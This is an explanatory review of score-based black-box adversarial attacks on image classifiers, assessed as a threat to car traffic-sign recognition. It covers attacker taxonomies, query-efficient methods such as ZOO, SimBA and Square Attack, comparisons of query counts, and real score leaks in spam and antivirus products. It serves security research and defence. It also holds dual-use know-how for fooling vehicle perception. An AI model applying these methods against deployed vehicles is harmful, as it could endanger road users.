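# Score-based black-box attacks on image classifiers as a model of the threat to deployed vehicle perception

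## What an attacker can know, see and try

An image classifier is a program that sorts pictures into a fixed set of classes, such as "stop sign" or "30 mph limit". In a score-based black-box attack, someone tries to make the classifier err by sending it pictures and reading the probability it assigns to each class, without seeing its inner workings. Many researchers treat this attacker as a fair model of the danger to cars that read the road through cameras. Such cars are already common. In *Revisiting Physical-World Adversarial Attack on Traffic Sign Recognition*, Wang, Xie and colleagues (2024) checked the websites and manuals of the 15 best-selling car brands in the United States in 2023. They found direct evidence that at least 13 had traffic sign recognition, which finds and reads road signs in camera images.

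NIST (2025), the US standards institute, dates the first demonstrated attacks on working classifiers to 2004, when researchers evaded the linear models then used in spam filters. In 2013 two groups independently found an effective way to compute inputs that mislead neural networks, the models behind most of today's computer vision.

### From pixels to a label

An image classifier receives a picture as a list of numbers. A square colour image 224 pixels wide has about 150,000 of them, one each for the red, green and blue of every pixel. A neural network passes these numbers through many layers of multiplication and addition. The arrangement of the layers is the network's architecture, and the multipliers are its weights, which it learned from labelled pictures during training. The last layer produces one raw number per class, and a standard formula converts these into scores, usually probabilities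 between 0 and 1 that add up to 1. The label is the class with the highest score.

Suppose a classifier looks at a photograph of a stop sign and returns 0.90 for "stop", 0.07 for "yield" and 0.03 for "speed limit". The label is "stop", and the margin, meaning the score of the correct class minus the highest score of any other class, is 0.83. In symbols, if f_y(x) is the score of the correct class y for image x, then

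margin(x) = f_y(x) − max f_j(x), taken over all classes j other than y.

Now someone alters the photograph slightly, and the scores become 0.55, 0.40 and 0.05. The margin has fallen to 0.15 but the label is the same, so a person who sees only labels would notice no change. Once the margin drops below zero, another class has the highest score and the label changes. *Dashed Line Defense* (2026), a paper on protecting classifiers from score-based attacks, counts an attack as successful at that point.

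### Adversarial examples

An adversarial example is an input that someone has altered, often slightly, so that a model misclassifies it. An untargeted attack succeeds if the model returns any wrong label, while a targeted attack requires a particular one, such as "speed limit" for a stop sign. In *SoK* (short for "systematization of knowledge"), a survey of black-box attacks on image classifiers, Suya, Suri and colleagues (2023) point out that nearly all this work assumes the alteration leaves the true class unchanged. Replacing a stop sign with a real yield sign doesn't meet this assumption, because a classifier that then reads "yield" is correct.

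To keep the true class fixed, researchers usually write the altered image as x + δ and require the size of δ to stay below some small number ε. In the most common version, the attacker may change every pixel, but none by more than ε. Carlini, Athalye and colleagues (2019), in *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness*, call this rule highly limited and concede that it matches real threats imperfectly. They defend it because it is precise enough to test, and because a model that fails under it will almost certainly fail under more realistic conditions too. That inference concerns the model and leaves open whether anyone at the roadside could cause the necessary pixel changes.

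An attacker at the roadside can alter the sign but cannot directly set the pixels the camera records. Light, distance and viewing angle all change the image that reaches the classifier, so a physical alteration has to work despite those changes. Most physical attacks on sign recognition therefore use stickers on a real sign or a printed poster that covers or imitates one, and passers-by can often see these alterations. Wang and colleagues divide the attacks by effect into hiding attacks, which stop the system from detecting a real sign, and appearing attacks, which make it detect a sign that is not there. A hiding attack has no exact counterpart against a plain classifier, which gives every image some label.

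### The parts of a threat model

A threat model describes what an attacker wants, knows, can observe and can change. Carlini and colleagues divide it into goals, knowledge and capabilities. They argue that without a threat model nobody can falsify the claim that a defence works, because its designers can always reply that a successful attacker had powers they never meant to cover. They also caution that real adversaries may have little financial reason to harm self-driving cars, a point the vehicle literature seldom repeats.

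Authors differ on whether access to a model's scores counts as attacker knowledge or capability. Carlini and colleagues count access to predicted probabilities as knowledge. NIST lists "query access" as a capability and limits knowledge to what the attacker has learned about the system itself. Under NIST's definitions, a white-box attacker knows everything about the system, a black-box attacker knows little or nothing, and a gray-box attacker knows something in between, such as the architecture but not the weights.

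For vehicles, it is useful to separate what an attacker knows from what the attacker can observe, because an attacker can have one without the other. *Beyond Crash* (2026) describes an attacker who drives ahead of the victim and uses a screen on the rear of the car to show patterns meant to influence the victim's driving. In the gray-box version, the attacker already has the weights of the victim's model or a similar one, but never receives the victim's live outputs and has to estimate its behaviour from outside with cameras or laser sensors. A score-based attacker receives live outputs but doesn't have the weights.

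### Placing the attackers

Suya and colleagues gathered 164 black-box attacks from 2014 to 2023 and sorted them by their assumptions, using a taxonomy with four dimensions.

Attackers differ first in whether they can query the model before the final attempt. A query is one input sent to the model together with the answer observed. Someone who writes malware to evade a stranger's virus scanner may have no way to test it first. Others can query but face a charge per request, a rate limit or the risk of arousing suspicion. Researchers represent all of these constraints with a query budget, which *Mitigating Black-Box Score-Based Query Attacks via Gradient Confusion* (2026) defines as a cap on the number of queries. Suya and colleagues describe an attacker who has the model on their own hardware, inside an encrypted enclave, and can query it without limit. A car owner is in a partly similar position,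 since they have the car's computer but cannot see its contents. Having the computer does not necessarily let the owner read the model's scores.

The second dimension is how detailed the feedback is. The model may return the score of every class, the scores of only the top k classes, or only the top label. Online services often return the top k scores because a general image-labelling service may have tens of thousands of labels, and few customers want a score for each.

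The last two dimensions are the quality and quantity of the attacker's own data. Quality is whether that data overlaps not at all, partly or completely with the target's training data. Quantity is whether there is enough of it to train a useful model. An attacker who downloads a ready-made model counts as having no data, and quality is then judged by the data used to train that model.

The table compares five attackers along these dimensions. The taxonomy covers only black-box attacks, but the table includes the white-box attacker for comparison.

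| Attacker | Interactive queries | Feedback | Quality of own data | Quantity of own data |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| White-box | Unlimited, on a private copy | All scores, plus gradients | Not needed | Not needed |
| Score-based | Yes | Score of every class | Often no overlap; closely matching data can save queries | Often none |
| Top-k | Yes | Scores of the k highest classes | No overlap | None |
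| Label-only | Yes | Winning class | Usually no overlap | Usually none |
| Transfer | No | Nothing before the final attempt | Mostly complete overlap | From none, with a ready-made model, to enough to train one |

The gradient in the first row lists how fast an output changes as each input number changes. An attacker who has the weights can compute it exactly and use it to choose which way to change every pixel at once. Score-based attackers can't compute it directly, so some estimate it from how scores change between queries, while others try random changes and keep those that help. *Adversarial Examples in Environment Perception for Automated Driving* (Yan and Yin, 2025) calls a query attack score-based if the model returns a vector of confidences and decision-based if it returns a single category. Decision-based attacks are also called label-only or hard-label attacks. A transfer attacker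 prepares the adversarial example on a substitute model they have full access to, then uses it on the target in the hope that both models make the same mistake.

Some real attacks span more than one row. Suya and colleagues call an attack hybrid when it combines a substitute model with queries to the target, for example by starting the search from an image that already fools the substitute.

Research has also concentrated on a few parts of this space. Before their own experiments, Suya and colleagues found only one attack designed for top-k feedback, although they consider it the most likely situation with deployed online classifiers. They found none that assumed the attacker has plenty of data with little or no overlap with the target's training data, and they suspect this may be the most relevant case in practice. It seems very close to the situation of someone who wants to attack a car,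 because photographs of road signs are easy to collect in bulk and the manufacturer's training set is private.

### A stop sign's way through the car

In a vehicle, the single classifier discussed so far is one stage in a longer chain, if it exists as a separate part. In *Robust Vision Systems for Connected and Autonomous Vehicles*, Gupta and Passerone (2026) divide this chain into four steps: sensing, data processing, perception, and sending a structured description of the surroundings to the planning and control software.

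As a car approaches a stop sign, its camera records a series of frames. The software filters and calibrates them and, if the vehicle also has radar or lidar (ranging by laser), may merge them with those sensors' readings. At this stage, the software has not yet produced any class scores. A bystander can see the sign and any sticker on it, but not how the car's software interprets the sign.

Scores first appear at detection, when a detector searches the whole frame for objects and returns a set of boxes, each with a class and a confidence. This is harder than classification because the detector has to decide whether there is a sign and where it is, as well as what kind it is. Some designs pass the contents of each box to a separate classifier, which produces its own scores, while others detect and classify in one network. In both designs, the scores that an attacker needs are in the perception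 software's working memory on the car's computer, and occupants don't see them during ordinary driving.

The next stage is tracking, which links the detections in successive frames so that the software treats them as one object. Wang and colleagues note that ordinary tracking keeps a detection only briefly, typically for under three seconds. They found that the commercial sign recognition systems they tested keep a detected sign's type and location until the car has passed the sign. The scores for any one frame may therefore have no effect on what the car finally shows.

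The perception software then passes the planner a list of objects with their positions, velocities and class labels. The list may also include confidence scores, since Gupta and Passerone count them among the outputs that a designer should protect. The planner uses the list to choose a path and a speed, and the control software turns the plan into throttle, steering and braking. The scores no longer appear separately after this stage, but anybody on the pavement can see the resulting decision, such as whether the car stops.

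People inside the car can also see the dashboard, where a sign recognition system displays the sign it has read. In many cars the system only displays the sign and leaves the driver to respond, while some vehicles also act on the sign themselves. The display reveals something closer to a label than to a set of probabilities.

Some vehicles replace this chain with an end-to-end design, in which a single model maps sensor inputs directly to control actions such as a steering angle. Such a model may have no sign classes, and therefore no class scores for an attacker to read. The score-based threat model would then need restating before it applied.

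### Two kinds of black box

Papers on vehicle security use "black-box" to describe access to either the classifier or the whole car. *A Taxonomy of System-Level Attacks on Deep Learning Models in Autonomous Vehicles* (Jamshidiyan Tehrani, Kim and colleagues, 2024) separates the two. An attacker with model-level black-box access knows only the inputs a model accepts and the outputs it produces. An attacker with system-level black-box access knows only what goes into the vehicle's sensors and how the vehicle acts, and sees no internal component. Score-based access is model-level, because the scores are a model's output. An attacker with only system-level access can hold an altered sign in front of the camera and watch the car brake or drive on, but receives no probabilities.

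An attacker can have white-box access to a model but only black-box access to the system around it, as when a researcher downloads a published lane-keeping network but knows nothing of the software that acts on its output. Jamshidiyan Tehrani and colleagues screened 9,748 papers and kept 21 that attacked a vehicle's learned components and reported a failure of the vehicle itself. Most of the 21 assume this combination. Only four assume black-box access to the model, which the researchers consider more feasible in the real world.

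An attack can also be black-box at one level and grey-box at another. In *Dynamic Deception*, a simulator study of patterned clothing on pedestrians, Jamshidiyan Tehrani, Gabriel and colleagues (2026) prepared their patterns on a substitute model, which makes the attack black-box at the model level. They class it as grey-box at the system level because they had partial knowledge of the hardware specifications that the driving software uses. Readers of a summary that called this attack only "black-box" could not tell whether the attacker lacked knowledge of the model or of the system.

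An attack may change one model's output on one frame, or it may achieve system-level success by changing what the vehicle shows or does. Researchers have mostly measured changes in model outputs. *SoK* (2022), a survey of AI security in autonomous driving, found that 90.5% of the works it examined tested individual components and only 25.4% (16 of 63) tested the driving behaviour of a whole system.

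Researchers disagree about which attacker a maker of vehicle perception should plan for. Some think an attacker can realistically query a deployed model and read its scores. The attacker might do this by operating another vehicle that runs the same or a similar model, which *Robustness of LLM-enabled vehicle trajectory prediction under data security threats* (2025) suggests as a way to make queries in general. Others think a real attacker sees less, possibly no model output at all, which is why Wang and colleagues treat the transfer attack as the most realistic threat to commercial sign recognition. Carlini and colleagues argue that defenders of any kind of system should assume an attacker with complete knowledge, because a system that withstands that attacker will also withstand those who know less.

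## What probabilities reveal, compared with full access and with labels alone

In the earlier example, the classifier gave a photograph of a stop sign 0.90 for "stop", 0.07 for "yield" and 0.03 for "speed limit". If an attacker slightly alters a few pixels and sends the picture again, the classifier might return 0.84, 0.13 and 0.03. The label is "stop" both times, but its margin over "yield" has fallen from 0.83 to 0.71.

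A score-based attacker learns from these two queries that the change helped and that "yield" is the class gaining on "stop". They can keep the change and try adding another. If the scores had come back as 0.92, 0.05 and 0.03, the margin would have risen to 0.87 and the attacker would have dropped the change. A label-only attacker who sends the same pictures gets "stop" both times and cannot tell whether the change helped. A white-box attacker could have worked out the change's effect before making it.

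Some systems return only the winning class and its score. An attacker who sees that score fall from 0.90 to 0.84 can bound the margin but can't calculate it exactly. The three scores add up to 1, so the two hidden scores share 0.10 before the change and 0.16 after it. The larger hidden score is between half and all of that share, which puts the margin between 0.80 and 0.85 before the change and between 0.68 and 0.76 after it. These ranges don't overlap, so the attacker knows that the margin fell. With more classes the ranges widen and can overlap, but a falling top score is still a good sign for an attacker who will accept any wrong label. A targeted attacker who wants "speed limit" is much worse off, because the score of that class is hidden.

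### From scores to slopes

Score-based attackers usually treat the margin as a loss, a number that an algorithm tries to minimize. *Square Attack* (Andriushchenko, Croce and colleagues, 2019) defines the task as finding the image with the smallest margin among all images within a distance ε of the original.

*ZOO* (Chen, Zhang and colleagues, 2017), an early score-based attack, compares the logarithms of the two leading scores instead of the scores themselves, because a well-trained network often gives one class almost all the probability. If the top two scores go from 0.9990 and 0.0006 to 0.9985 and 0.0011, the margin falls only from 0.9984 to 0.9974. The difference between their natural logarithms falls from 7.4 to 6.8, a much clearer change. An attacker can therefore learn a good deal even from a very confident classifier, if it returns scores with enough decimal places.

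Trying one change at a time is slow, and the gradient offers a shortcut because it covers every possible small change at once. Chen, Zhang and colleagues estimate its i-th entry with a standard formula, the two-sided finite difference:

ĝ_i = [f(x + h·e_i) − f(x − h·e_i)] / 2h

Here f is the loss, h is a small step and e_i is a change to only the i-th number in the image. Suppose that raising one red value by 0.01 gives a margin of 0.828 and lowering it by 0.01 gives 0.832. The slope is (0.828 − 0.832) / 0.02 = −0.2, so a brighter red at that spot lowers the margin. The error of the estimate shrinks with the square of h, so halving the step cuts the error to about a quarter. Chen, Zhang and colleagues add that attackers seldom need accurate slopes. One well-known white-box attack uses only the signs of the slopes.

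Measuring each slope takes two queries, and a colour image of 150 by 150 pixels has 67,500 numbers, each with its own slope. A white-box attacker obtains all the slopes in one pass by backpropagation, a calculation that runs from the output back through the layers and that developers also use to train networks. A score-based attacker who measures each slope separately needs 135,000 queries. These slopes hold only close to the current image, so the next step requires another 135,000. For Inception v3, a widely used image network of the time that takes images of 299 by 299 pixels, Chen, Zhang and colleagues calculated that one full gradient requires 536,406 queries.

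In principle, an attacker can get the same slopes from the scores as from the weights, using two queries for each slope. In practice, the disadvantage of having only the scores depends on the size of the image. On CIFAR-10, whose images are only 32 pixels wide, ZOO fooled the classifier every time in untargeted attacks, as did the white-box attack it was modelled on. ZOO's changes were nearly as small, with an average Euclidean size (the square root of the sum of the squared changes) of 0.200 against 0.180, but each attack took 3.4 minutes instead of 0.2.

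On ImageNet, a large set of photographs in 1,000 classes, the gap was wider. The white-box attack succeeded on all 150 images, while ZOO succeeded on 88.9% of them and made changes about three times as large. Each ZOO attack was limited to 192,000 slope estimates, fewer than the 268,203 numbers in one image, so it never measured a complete gradient. It succeeded mostly because it searched coarse patterns instead of individual pixels.

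### Fewer queries from the same scores

Later attacks avoid estimating the gradient one pixel value at a time. One approach changes all the values at once in a random pattern and uses the resulting change in the scores to calculate the slope along that pattern. Averaging several patterns, each weighted by its slope, gives a direction roughly along the gradient. Ilyas, Engstrom and colleagues (2018) used this approach in *Black-box Adversarial Attacks with Limited Queries and Information* and estimated that it needs two to three orders of magnitude fewer queries than earlier gradient estimates, including ZOO's. They did not compare it directly with ZOO, partly because the two attacks measure the size of a change to the image differently.

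Random search keeps the random changes that lower the loss and drops the rest, so it needs no gradient estimate. *Simple Black-box Adversarial Attacks* (Guo, Gardner and colleagues, 2019) shows why this is efficient. Its attack, SimBA, tries a pattern and, if that doesn't help, the opposite pattern. On ResNet-50, another common image network, one of the two lowered the correct class's probability for 73% of single-pixel changes and for 98% of smooth patterns spread across the image. Since most changes work either as tried or reversed, the attacker has little need to find the one that lowers the probability fastest.

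Untargeted SimBA uses only the probability of the correct class. Until the label changes, this is also the top score, so the attack doesn't need the other 999 scores. For untargeted attacks, access to every class's score therefore adds little to access to the top score alone.

Guo and colleagues also bounded how far such a search can move an image from the original. Because their patterns are at right angles to one another, T steps of size s change the image by a Euclidean distance of at most s√T, so a hundred steps change it by at most ten times as much as one step. An attacker can save queries by taking larger steps, but the altered image then ends up further from the original, so a low query count may only reflect a larger allowed change. *Revisiting Adversarial Perception Attacks and Defense Methods on Autonomous Driving Systems* (2025), which applies SimBA to driving perception, gives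 the same bound and still describes the attack as a strong baseline.

The choice of random change greatly affects how many queries an attack needs. Andriushchenko and colleagues altered whole square patches, because the early layers of these networks process small groups of neighbouring pixels. On ResNet-50, their attack averaged 73 queries with uniform squares and 401 with the same number of pixels scattered at random. They also proved that a variant of the search, given enough steps, reaches a point where the gradient is close to zero. This explains why the search makes progress, but the classifier may still be correct at that point, so the proof doesn't guarantee a successful attack.

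### What an attacker can learn from labels

A label-only attacker sees only whether the margin is positive or negative. *HopSkipJumpAttack* (Chen, Jordan and Wainwright, 2019) builds its label-only attack on this observation. As long as the margin is positive, every query returns the same label, so the attacker could try a thousand small changes to the stop sign without learning which ones helped.

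Labels alone can also supply gradient information, but only near the decision boundary, the set of images on which the two leading classes tie. Suppose the classifier gives an altered stop sign 0.48 for "stop", 0.48 for "yield" and 0.04 for "speed limit". Almost any small change will make either "stop" or "yield" the top label, which shows whether the change helped the attacker. HopSkipJump averages many of these yes-or-no answers to estimate the gradient's direction. Chen, Jordan and Wainwright proved that the expected estimate approaches the true direction as the test changes shrink. The attacker has to use additional queries to reach the boundary and stay near it.

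For this reason, many label-only attacks work in the opposite direction from score-based ones. They start with an image that the classifier already gets wrong, however odd it looks, and move it towards the original while keeping the wrong label. *Decision-Based Adversarial Attacks* (Brendel, Rauber and Bethge, 2017) introduced the Boundary Attack, the first such method that worked on large networks. Its final changes were about as small as those of white-box attacks, which use the network's weights. On ResNet-50, the median squared change per pixel value was 1.0 × 10⁻⁷, compared with 2.2 × 10⁻⁷ and 0.75 × 10⁻⁷ for two leading white-box attacks.

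Ilyas and colleagues made up for missing scores another way, by adding random noise to a picture many times and counting how often the classifier still returned the label they wanted. A picture near the edge of a class loses its label under noise more often than one well inside it, so the count can stand in for a score. An attacker who sees only labels can therefore estimate a rough score, but each estimate takes many queries.

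### Query counts from 2017 to 2019

The table lists historical results for the best-known attacks of that period. Researchers measured them on networks that were already standard then, and none of the targets was a road-sign classifier. A pixel limit of 0.05 means no pixel value may change by more than 5% of the full brightness range. MNIST is a collection of handwritten digits.

| Attack and goal | Feedback | Images and model | Limit on the change | Queries | Success |
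|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ZOO, untargeted | All scores | ImageNet, Inception v3 | None fixed; average Euclidean size 1.20 | At most about 384,000 | 88.9% |
| Ilyas and colleagues, targeted | All scores | ImageNet, Inception v3 | 0.05 per pixel value | Median 11,550 | 99.2% |
| Ilyas and colleagues, targeted | Top score only | ImageNet, Inception v3 | 0.05 per pixel value | Median 49,624 | 93.6% |
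| Ilyas and colleagues, targeted | Label only | ImageNet, Inception v3 | 0.05 per pixel value | Median 2.7 million | 90% |
| SimBA, untargeted | All scores | ImageNet, ResNet-50 | None fixed; average Euclidean size 3.98 | Mean 1,665 | 98.6% |
| Square Attack, untargeted | All scores | ImageNet, ResNet-50 | 0.05 per pixel value | Mean 73 | 100% |
| Square Attack, untargeted | All scores | ImageNet, ResNet-50 | Euclidean size 5 | Mean 616 | 99.3% |
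| Boundary Attack, untargeted | Label only | ImageNet, ResNet-50 | None fixed; average Euclidean size 5.98 | Mean 123,407 | 100% |
| HopSkipJump | Label only | MNIST, several defended models | None fixed; the attack seeks the smallest change | Same budget for every attack in the test | Better overall than Boundary Attack |

The ZOO figure follows from its cap of 192,000 slope estimates, each of which takes two queries. The Boundary Attack figures come from Guo and colleagues, who took them from another team's rerun. The Boundary Attack has a perfect success rate because it starts from an image that already fools the classifier. HopSkipJump has no query count because its designers, Chen, Jordan and Wainwright, gave every attack in that test the same number of queries, according to the summary in *Back in Black* (2021), a comparative evaluation of black-box attacks.

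The figures in the query column are not directly comparable, so they don't rank the attacks. Some rows are for targeted attacks, which are much harder with 1,000 classes. Some give means and others medians, and a few images that need many queries can pull the mean far above the median, as with SimBA, whose mean is 1,665 and median 944. The Square Attack averages also leave out the images on which the attack failed.

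The limit on how much the attacker can change the image may matter most. Both Square Attack rows concern the same network, but the second lists more than eight times as many queries. The attacker in the first row can make larger changes. On an image 224 pixels wide, changing every pixel value by 0.05 amounts to a Euclidean size of about 19, nearly four times the limit of 5 in the second row.

Results for a single attack also vary between teams. Ilyas and colleagues reported a median of 11,550 queries and 99.2% success for their score-based attack in the harder, targeted setting. When Guo and colleagues ran it untargeted on ResNet-50, they measured a mean of 28,174 queries and 85.4% success. The different networks and statistics explain part of the gap, but there is still little reason to trust a comparison across papers that relies on a twofold or threefold difference.

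Comparisons within one study are safer, and the three rows from Ilyas and colleagues give the cleanest one in the table. The same team attacked the same network with the same pixel limit and goal, varying only the feedback and the number of images (100 for the label-only test and 1,000 for the others). The median number of queries rose by a factor of about four when the attacker saw only the top score, and by more than 230 when it saw only labels.

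Much of that last factor reflects how new label-only attacks were in 2018. A year later, Guo and colleagues listed a label-only attack that averaged 30,000 queries, close to the 28,174 they had measured for the score-based attack of Ilyas and colleagues. Their own best score-based result was 1,283 queries, so the leading label-only attack in their comparison still needed over twenty times as many queries as the leading score-based one. Label-only attacks have kept improving, and *ADBA* (2024) introduced one that outperformed four leading label-only attacks on six ImageNet models.

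Against VGG-16, an older network, Square Attack needed a median of one query under the 0.05 pixel limit. In at least half of the successful attacks, the random starting pattern alone fooled the network, before the attacker had used any scores. An attacker who saw only labels, or no output at all, could have sent the same pattern, so these successes reflect how fragile the network was rather than the value of probabilities.

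Recent work still finds an advantage for scores, but this finding rests on less evidence than the number of papers suggests. *SoK*, the 2023 survey by Suya and colleagues, reports that within 10,000 queries, the best label-only attack succeeds 20% of the time, while attacks with full scores almost always succeed. *Mitigating Black-Box Score-Based Query Attacks via Gradient Confusion*, from 2026, describes score-based attacks as typically more query-efficient and more successful than label-only ones. It cites the 2018 paper by Ilyas and colleagues for its statement that score-based attacks are generally stronger.

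The 2025 survey by Yan and Yin lists 50 well-known attacks, of which 14 are score-based and 10 are label-only. It marks only two of the 50 as physical attacks, and both are white-box. Physical query attacks may still exist, since the survey set out to list digital methods. But the list indicates that the familiar query counts describe attackers who set pixel values directly, not attackers at the roadside.

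### When attackers with less information do better

With equal skill and the same number of queries, more access never hurts an attacker, who can always ignore the extra information. Someone with the weights can run a score-based attack on a private copy of the model, and someone with scores can read off the label. Published attacks that use more access aren't always stronger, because researchers have worked much harder on some kinds of access than on others.

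The clearest case is top-k feedback, where the attacker sees only the k highest scores. Suya and colleagues adapted Square Attack to this setting and compared it with the only earlier attack they had found for it, by Ilyas and colleagues. They ran both as targeted attacks with a limit of 100,000 queries and only the highest score visible. The new attack clearly beat the old one as the number of queries grew, and its success rate passed 30%. But SignFlip, which uses only the label, mostly did better than both.

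A targeted attacker needs to follow the score of the class they want, and top-1 feedback includes that score only while the class ranks first. SignFlip keeps the wanted class in first place throughout, so its user sees the score at every step but discards it. Suya and colleagues expect that using this information could raise success rates significantly, but found in their first attempts that adding it to label-only attacks is not straightforward.

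A system that returns only its top score is in principle more exposed than one that returns only labels. But among the attacks that Suya and colleagues tested in this setting, the stronger one used only the label, and it can be used against both systems. A maker of vehicle perception who ranked attackers by feedback alone would therefore put these published attacks in the wrong order. Anyone assessing a system that returns some scores should also test it with label-only attacks. The same applies when a defence alters the scores, since *Dashed Line Defense* notes that changing the scores while preserving the label does not affect those attacks.

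A score-based attack has also outperformed a white-box one. Andriushchenko and colleagues tested an MNIST classifier that its developers had hardened by training it on adversarial examples. Under a Euclidean limit of 2.5, a standard gradient-based attack with 100 restarts reduced the classifier's accuracy to 36.0%, while Square Attack reduced it to 2.4%. The network's gradients were misleading, a problem known as gradient masking, which hindered the gradient-based attack but not Square Attack, which uses only scores. A competent attacker with full access would have tried both methods, so a good result against gradient-based attacks alone is weak evidence that a classifier is robust.

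An attacker's access to substitute models can outweigh the kind of feedback the target returns. Suya and colleagues compared score-based attacks in a setting where the attacker also has four substitute models. Square Attack, which doesn't use the substitutes, averaged 2,317 queries. When they first tried images prepared on the substitutes and ran Square Attack only on those that failed, the average fell to 117, with 100% success in both cases. This reduced queries about twentyfold with no change in what the target returns, which is close to the gap between the leading score-based and label-only attacks in the 2019 comparison by Guo and colleagues.

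The saving depends on how well the substitutes match the target. Suya and colleagues place attacks of this type in the category of complete overlap with the target's training data, and cite evidence that attacks succeed much less often without a high overlap. An attacker without the car maker's private training images could probably expect a saving of less than a factor of twenty.

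## The case that an attacker can see a vehicle's probabilities

A car maker needs to worry about score-based attacks only if someone can get scores out of a car. Researchers who consider this realistic argue that scores are harder to contain than a model's weights. A maker can encrypt the weights and keep them inside the vehicle's computer, but the perception software computes new scores for every frame, and other software or an engineer investigating why a car missed a sign may need them. Scores could therefore appear in logs, diagnostic tools, developers' displays or the data that a camera supplier's unit sends to the rest of the car.

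The view that an attacker can see a vehicle's probabilities has been common for years. *Deep Learning-Based Autonomous Driving Systems* (2021), a survey of attacks and defences, calls black-box attacks "more realistic" for driving systems and lists score-based methods among them. *How stealthy is stealthy?* (Panebianco, D'Onghia and colleagues, 2025) calls the white-box attacker unrealistic and the score-based one realistic, on the grounds that computer vision systems commonly give out confidence scores.

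The paper's evidence comes from public image-recognition services, which often return the scores of the top few classes. The paper opens with self-driving vehicles, but this evidence is about online services, not cars. The experiments used animal photographs and tried to make a classifier label cats as dogs. Even in this setting, ordinary JPEG compression weakened most of the altered images. Only 2% of those made with SimBA and about 15% of those made with Square Attack lost less than 0.05 of their confidence.

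Data formats used in vehicle development provide somewhat closer evidence. ASAM, a standards body for the car industry, publishes the Open Simulation Interface, a format for exchanging data between simulators and driving software. It lets a sensor report several candidates for what one traffic sign might be. For the small plates mounted below a main sign, its *CandidateSupplementarySign Struct Reference* (ASAM, 2022) gives each candidate an optional probability between 0 and 1, and the probabilities must add up to 1. A score-based attacker would want this information. The format suggests that engineers see a use for passing class probabilities between components, though it doesn't prove that any car on sale transmits them.

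### Scores that leaked from other products

The best-documented leaks come from security software. MITRE, a US non-profit research organisation, keeps a public catalogue of attacks on AI systems called *ATLAS* (2020). In March 2025 it added an entry called *Discover AI Model Outputs*, which covers outputs "such as class scores" that a system does not need in order to function and that its makers did not intend for end users. MITRE says attackers may find these outputs in logs and API responses. According to a related entry, *AI-Enabled Product or Service*, people who simply use a product containing a model may also learn about the model's inferences from logs or metadata.

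MITRE labels the technique "Demonstrated" but labels some others "Realized". In two of its case studies of such demonstrations, the attackers were researchers.

In 2019 a team at Silent Break Security found that Proofpoint's email filter left its model's scores in email headers. The researchers sent many emails through the filter, recorded the scores, and trained a copy of the model on this data. They used the copy to learn which words improved an email's score, and could then write malicious emails that the real filter scored as safer.

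Proofpoint's *Response to CVE-2019-20364* (2020) rates the flaw as low severity, at 3.7 out of 10. The company says the exposed score was an interim value that it did not use directly to block spam, and that most customers also had a newer engine that updated its scoring in real time for each recipient. Proofpoint told customers they could remove the header without making the filter less effective. The header existed mainly because customers wanted to see the scores in other software.

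That last detail makes similar leaks in cars more plausible, because suppliers and manufacturers also have reasons to share intermediate results. But the researchers used the scores to build a substitute model and then ran a transfer attack, rather than adjusting one email step by step as a score-based attacker adjusts an image. Leaked scores can therefore help an attacker who never runs a score-based search.

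The other case is closer to a car owner's situation. Researchers at Skylight Cyber needed only their own copy of Cylance's antivirus product and its built-in detailed logging, which they switched on. The logs showed how the product scored a file's reputation and how it combined several models. From this the researchers discovered a second model that could overrule the first, and they then created a string of text that let malicious files pass when it was appended to them.

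Both products receive their input exactly as the attacker wrote it. A spam filter processes the words in the email itself, whereas a car's camera photographs a sign from a distance and in changing light. The two cases are good evidence that companies expose scores unintentionally, but much weaker evidence that exposed scores would be enough to attack a car.

### A typical study of road signs

Kumar, Vishnu and colleagues (2021) tested this attacker against a road-sign classifier in *Black-box Adversarial Attacks in Autonomous Vehicle Technology*. They argued that white-box attacks may not be realistic for automated vehicles and that researchers had studied black-box attacks very little.

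The images came from the German Traffic Sign Recognition Benchmark, a public collection with 43 classes of sign, about 39,000 training images and 12,000 test images. Each image shows a single sign with a narrow border. The target was a small two-layer network that classified 96% of unaltered images correctly. A second small network, with 94% accuracy, served as the substitute for a transfer attack.

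Kumar and colleagues compared a transfer attack, which used the substitute's gradients, with SimBA and M-SimBA. M-SimBA is their modification of SimBA, and it keeps changes that raise the probability of the leading wrong class. With the stop sign that scored 0.90 for "stop" and 0.07 for "yield", SimBA would search for changes that lower the 0.90, and M-SimBA for changes that raise the 0.07.

SimBA could be used against a system that reported only its top class and that class's confidence, but M-SimBA also needs the score of the second-ranked class.

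Both query attacks, SimBA and M-SimBA, succeeded more often with more iterations, and M-SimBA's success rate rose fastest. The transfer attack gained little from extra iterations. Larger steps lowered the success of all three attacks, which Kumar and colleagues attribute to overshooting. The transfer attack did very well with small steps but worst of the three with large ones. With large steps, the two query attacks ended at about the same success rate, but SimBA took longer to reach it. M-SimBA reduced the probability of the correct class to almost zero, while the transfer attack changed the scores least.

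Iteration counts are hard to compare as measures of threat, because each iteration of SimBA or M-SimBA uses one or two queries to the target, while an iteration of the transfer attack runs on the attacker's own substitute and uses none. An attacker with few chances to query a car might prefer the transfer attack even if it needed more iterations. The transfer attack also did well with small steps without using any scores from the target, although the transfer was probably easier because the substitute and target were similar in design and did the same task.

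Kumar and colleagues tested their attack only digitally, changing stored images without using a printed sign, camera or vehicle. Their diagram of the method begins with a camera on a car, but their experiment begins with images that have already been captured. They mention onboard diagnostics and cloud services as parts of a vehicle's attack surface, but they don't name an interface on a real car from which anyone could read the 43 probabilities. They doubted white-box attacks because a vehicle's sensor data involves many changing elements, which is also a reason to doubt a score-based attack that fits its changes to one stored image.

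Later work on signs leaves the same gap. *Adversarial Universal Stickers* (2025) looks for a single sticker pattern that makes a classifier misread many kinds of sign. Its attacker does not know the model's architecture, parameters or training data "but can observe its predictions". The threat model does not specify how the attacker observes the predictions or whether they include probabilities.

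### Querying one car to attack another

Some papers propose that an attacker could get access through another car of the same model, which should contain the same network if it runs the same software. The attacker could buy or rent one, test altered signs on it in private, and then use a successful alteration against someone else's car. Unlike an ordinary transfer attacker, this one would have tested the signs on a copy of the target network.

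*End-to-end Uncertainty-based Mitigation of Adversarial Attacks to Automated Lane Centering* (2021) contains an early version of the argument. Its attacker cannot modify the victim's vehicle or break into it through software, but can obtain a vehicle of the same model, drive it to collect data and reverse-engineer it. Published work on Teslas, discussed later, gives an idea of what that takes.

*Robustness of LLM-enabled vehicle trajectory prediction under data security threats* (2025) offers a newer version of this argument. It suggests that an attacker could operate another vehicle, on the basis that manufacturers increasingly share language-model platforms across vehicles. If this is right, the argument is stronger, because one purchased car could stand in for several others.

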